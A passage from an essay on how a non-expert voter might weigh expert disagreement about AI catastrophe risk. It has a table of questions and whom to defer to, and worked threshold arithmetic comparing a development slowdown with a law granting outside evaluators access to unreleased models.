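| How do companies train models, and what could a regulator measure? | Deference to engineers, including some outside the companies |
| What have current models done, and under what conditions? | Deference to evaluators, and to companies when they report something embarrassing |
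| How capable will models be in a year or two? | Aggregated forecasts, which have mostly been too low |
| What would a slowdown cost, and would other countries slow down too? | Aggregated forecasts where they exist, with economists and foreign-policy specialists as advisers |
| How likely is a catastrophe? | The whole range of estimates, since there is no clear authority |
| How much risk is acceptable, and who should bear it? | One's own judgement |

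Suppose the nurse has worked through the first four rows and thinks that a two-year slowdown would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth. She decides that the slowdown would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least one percentage point, which is a value judgement she has to make herself. She should then support the slowdown if the risk is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is one point.

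In the 2023 debate, the worried group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, so the slowdown passes her test only with the worried group's figure. The experts haven't settled the matter for her. If she has to vote on it, she must decide how much weight to give each group and admit that she could easily be wrong.

A less burdensome policy might pass her test on both figures. Suppose a law giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models would also cut the risk by a tenth, and she would accept its burden for a reduction of 0.01 points. On the sceptics' estimate, the law would lower the risk by 0.012 points, just enough for her to support it. She could then do so without knowing which group is right about the risk, though she would still be relying on someone's guess that the law would cut it by a tenth.

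A non-expert should choose her thresholds before she looks up the estimates. People's wishes and their beliefs about AI tend to go together, as Field's survey found. Someone who already knows the estimates can easily pick a threshold that gives the answer they wanted.
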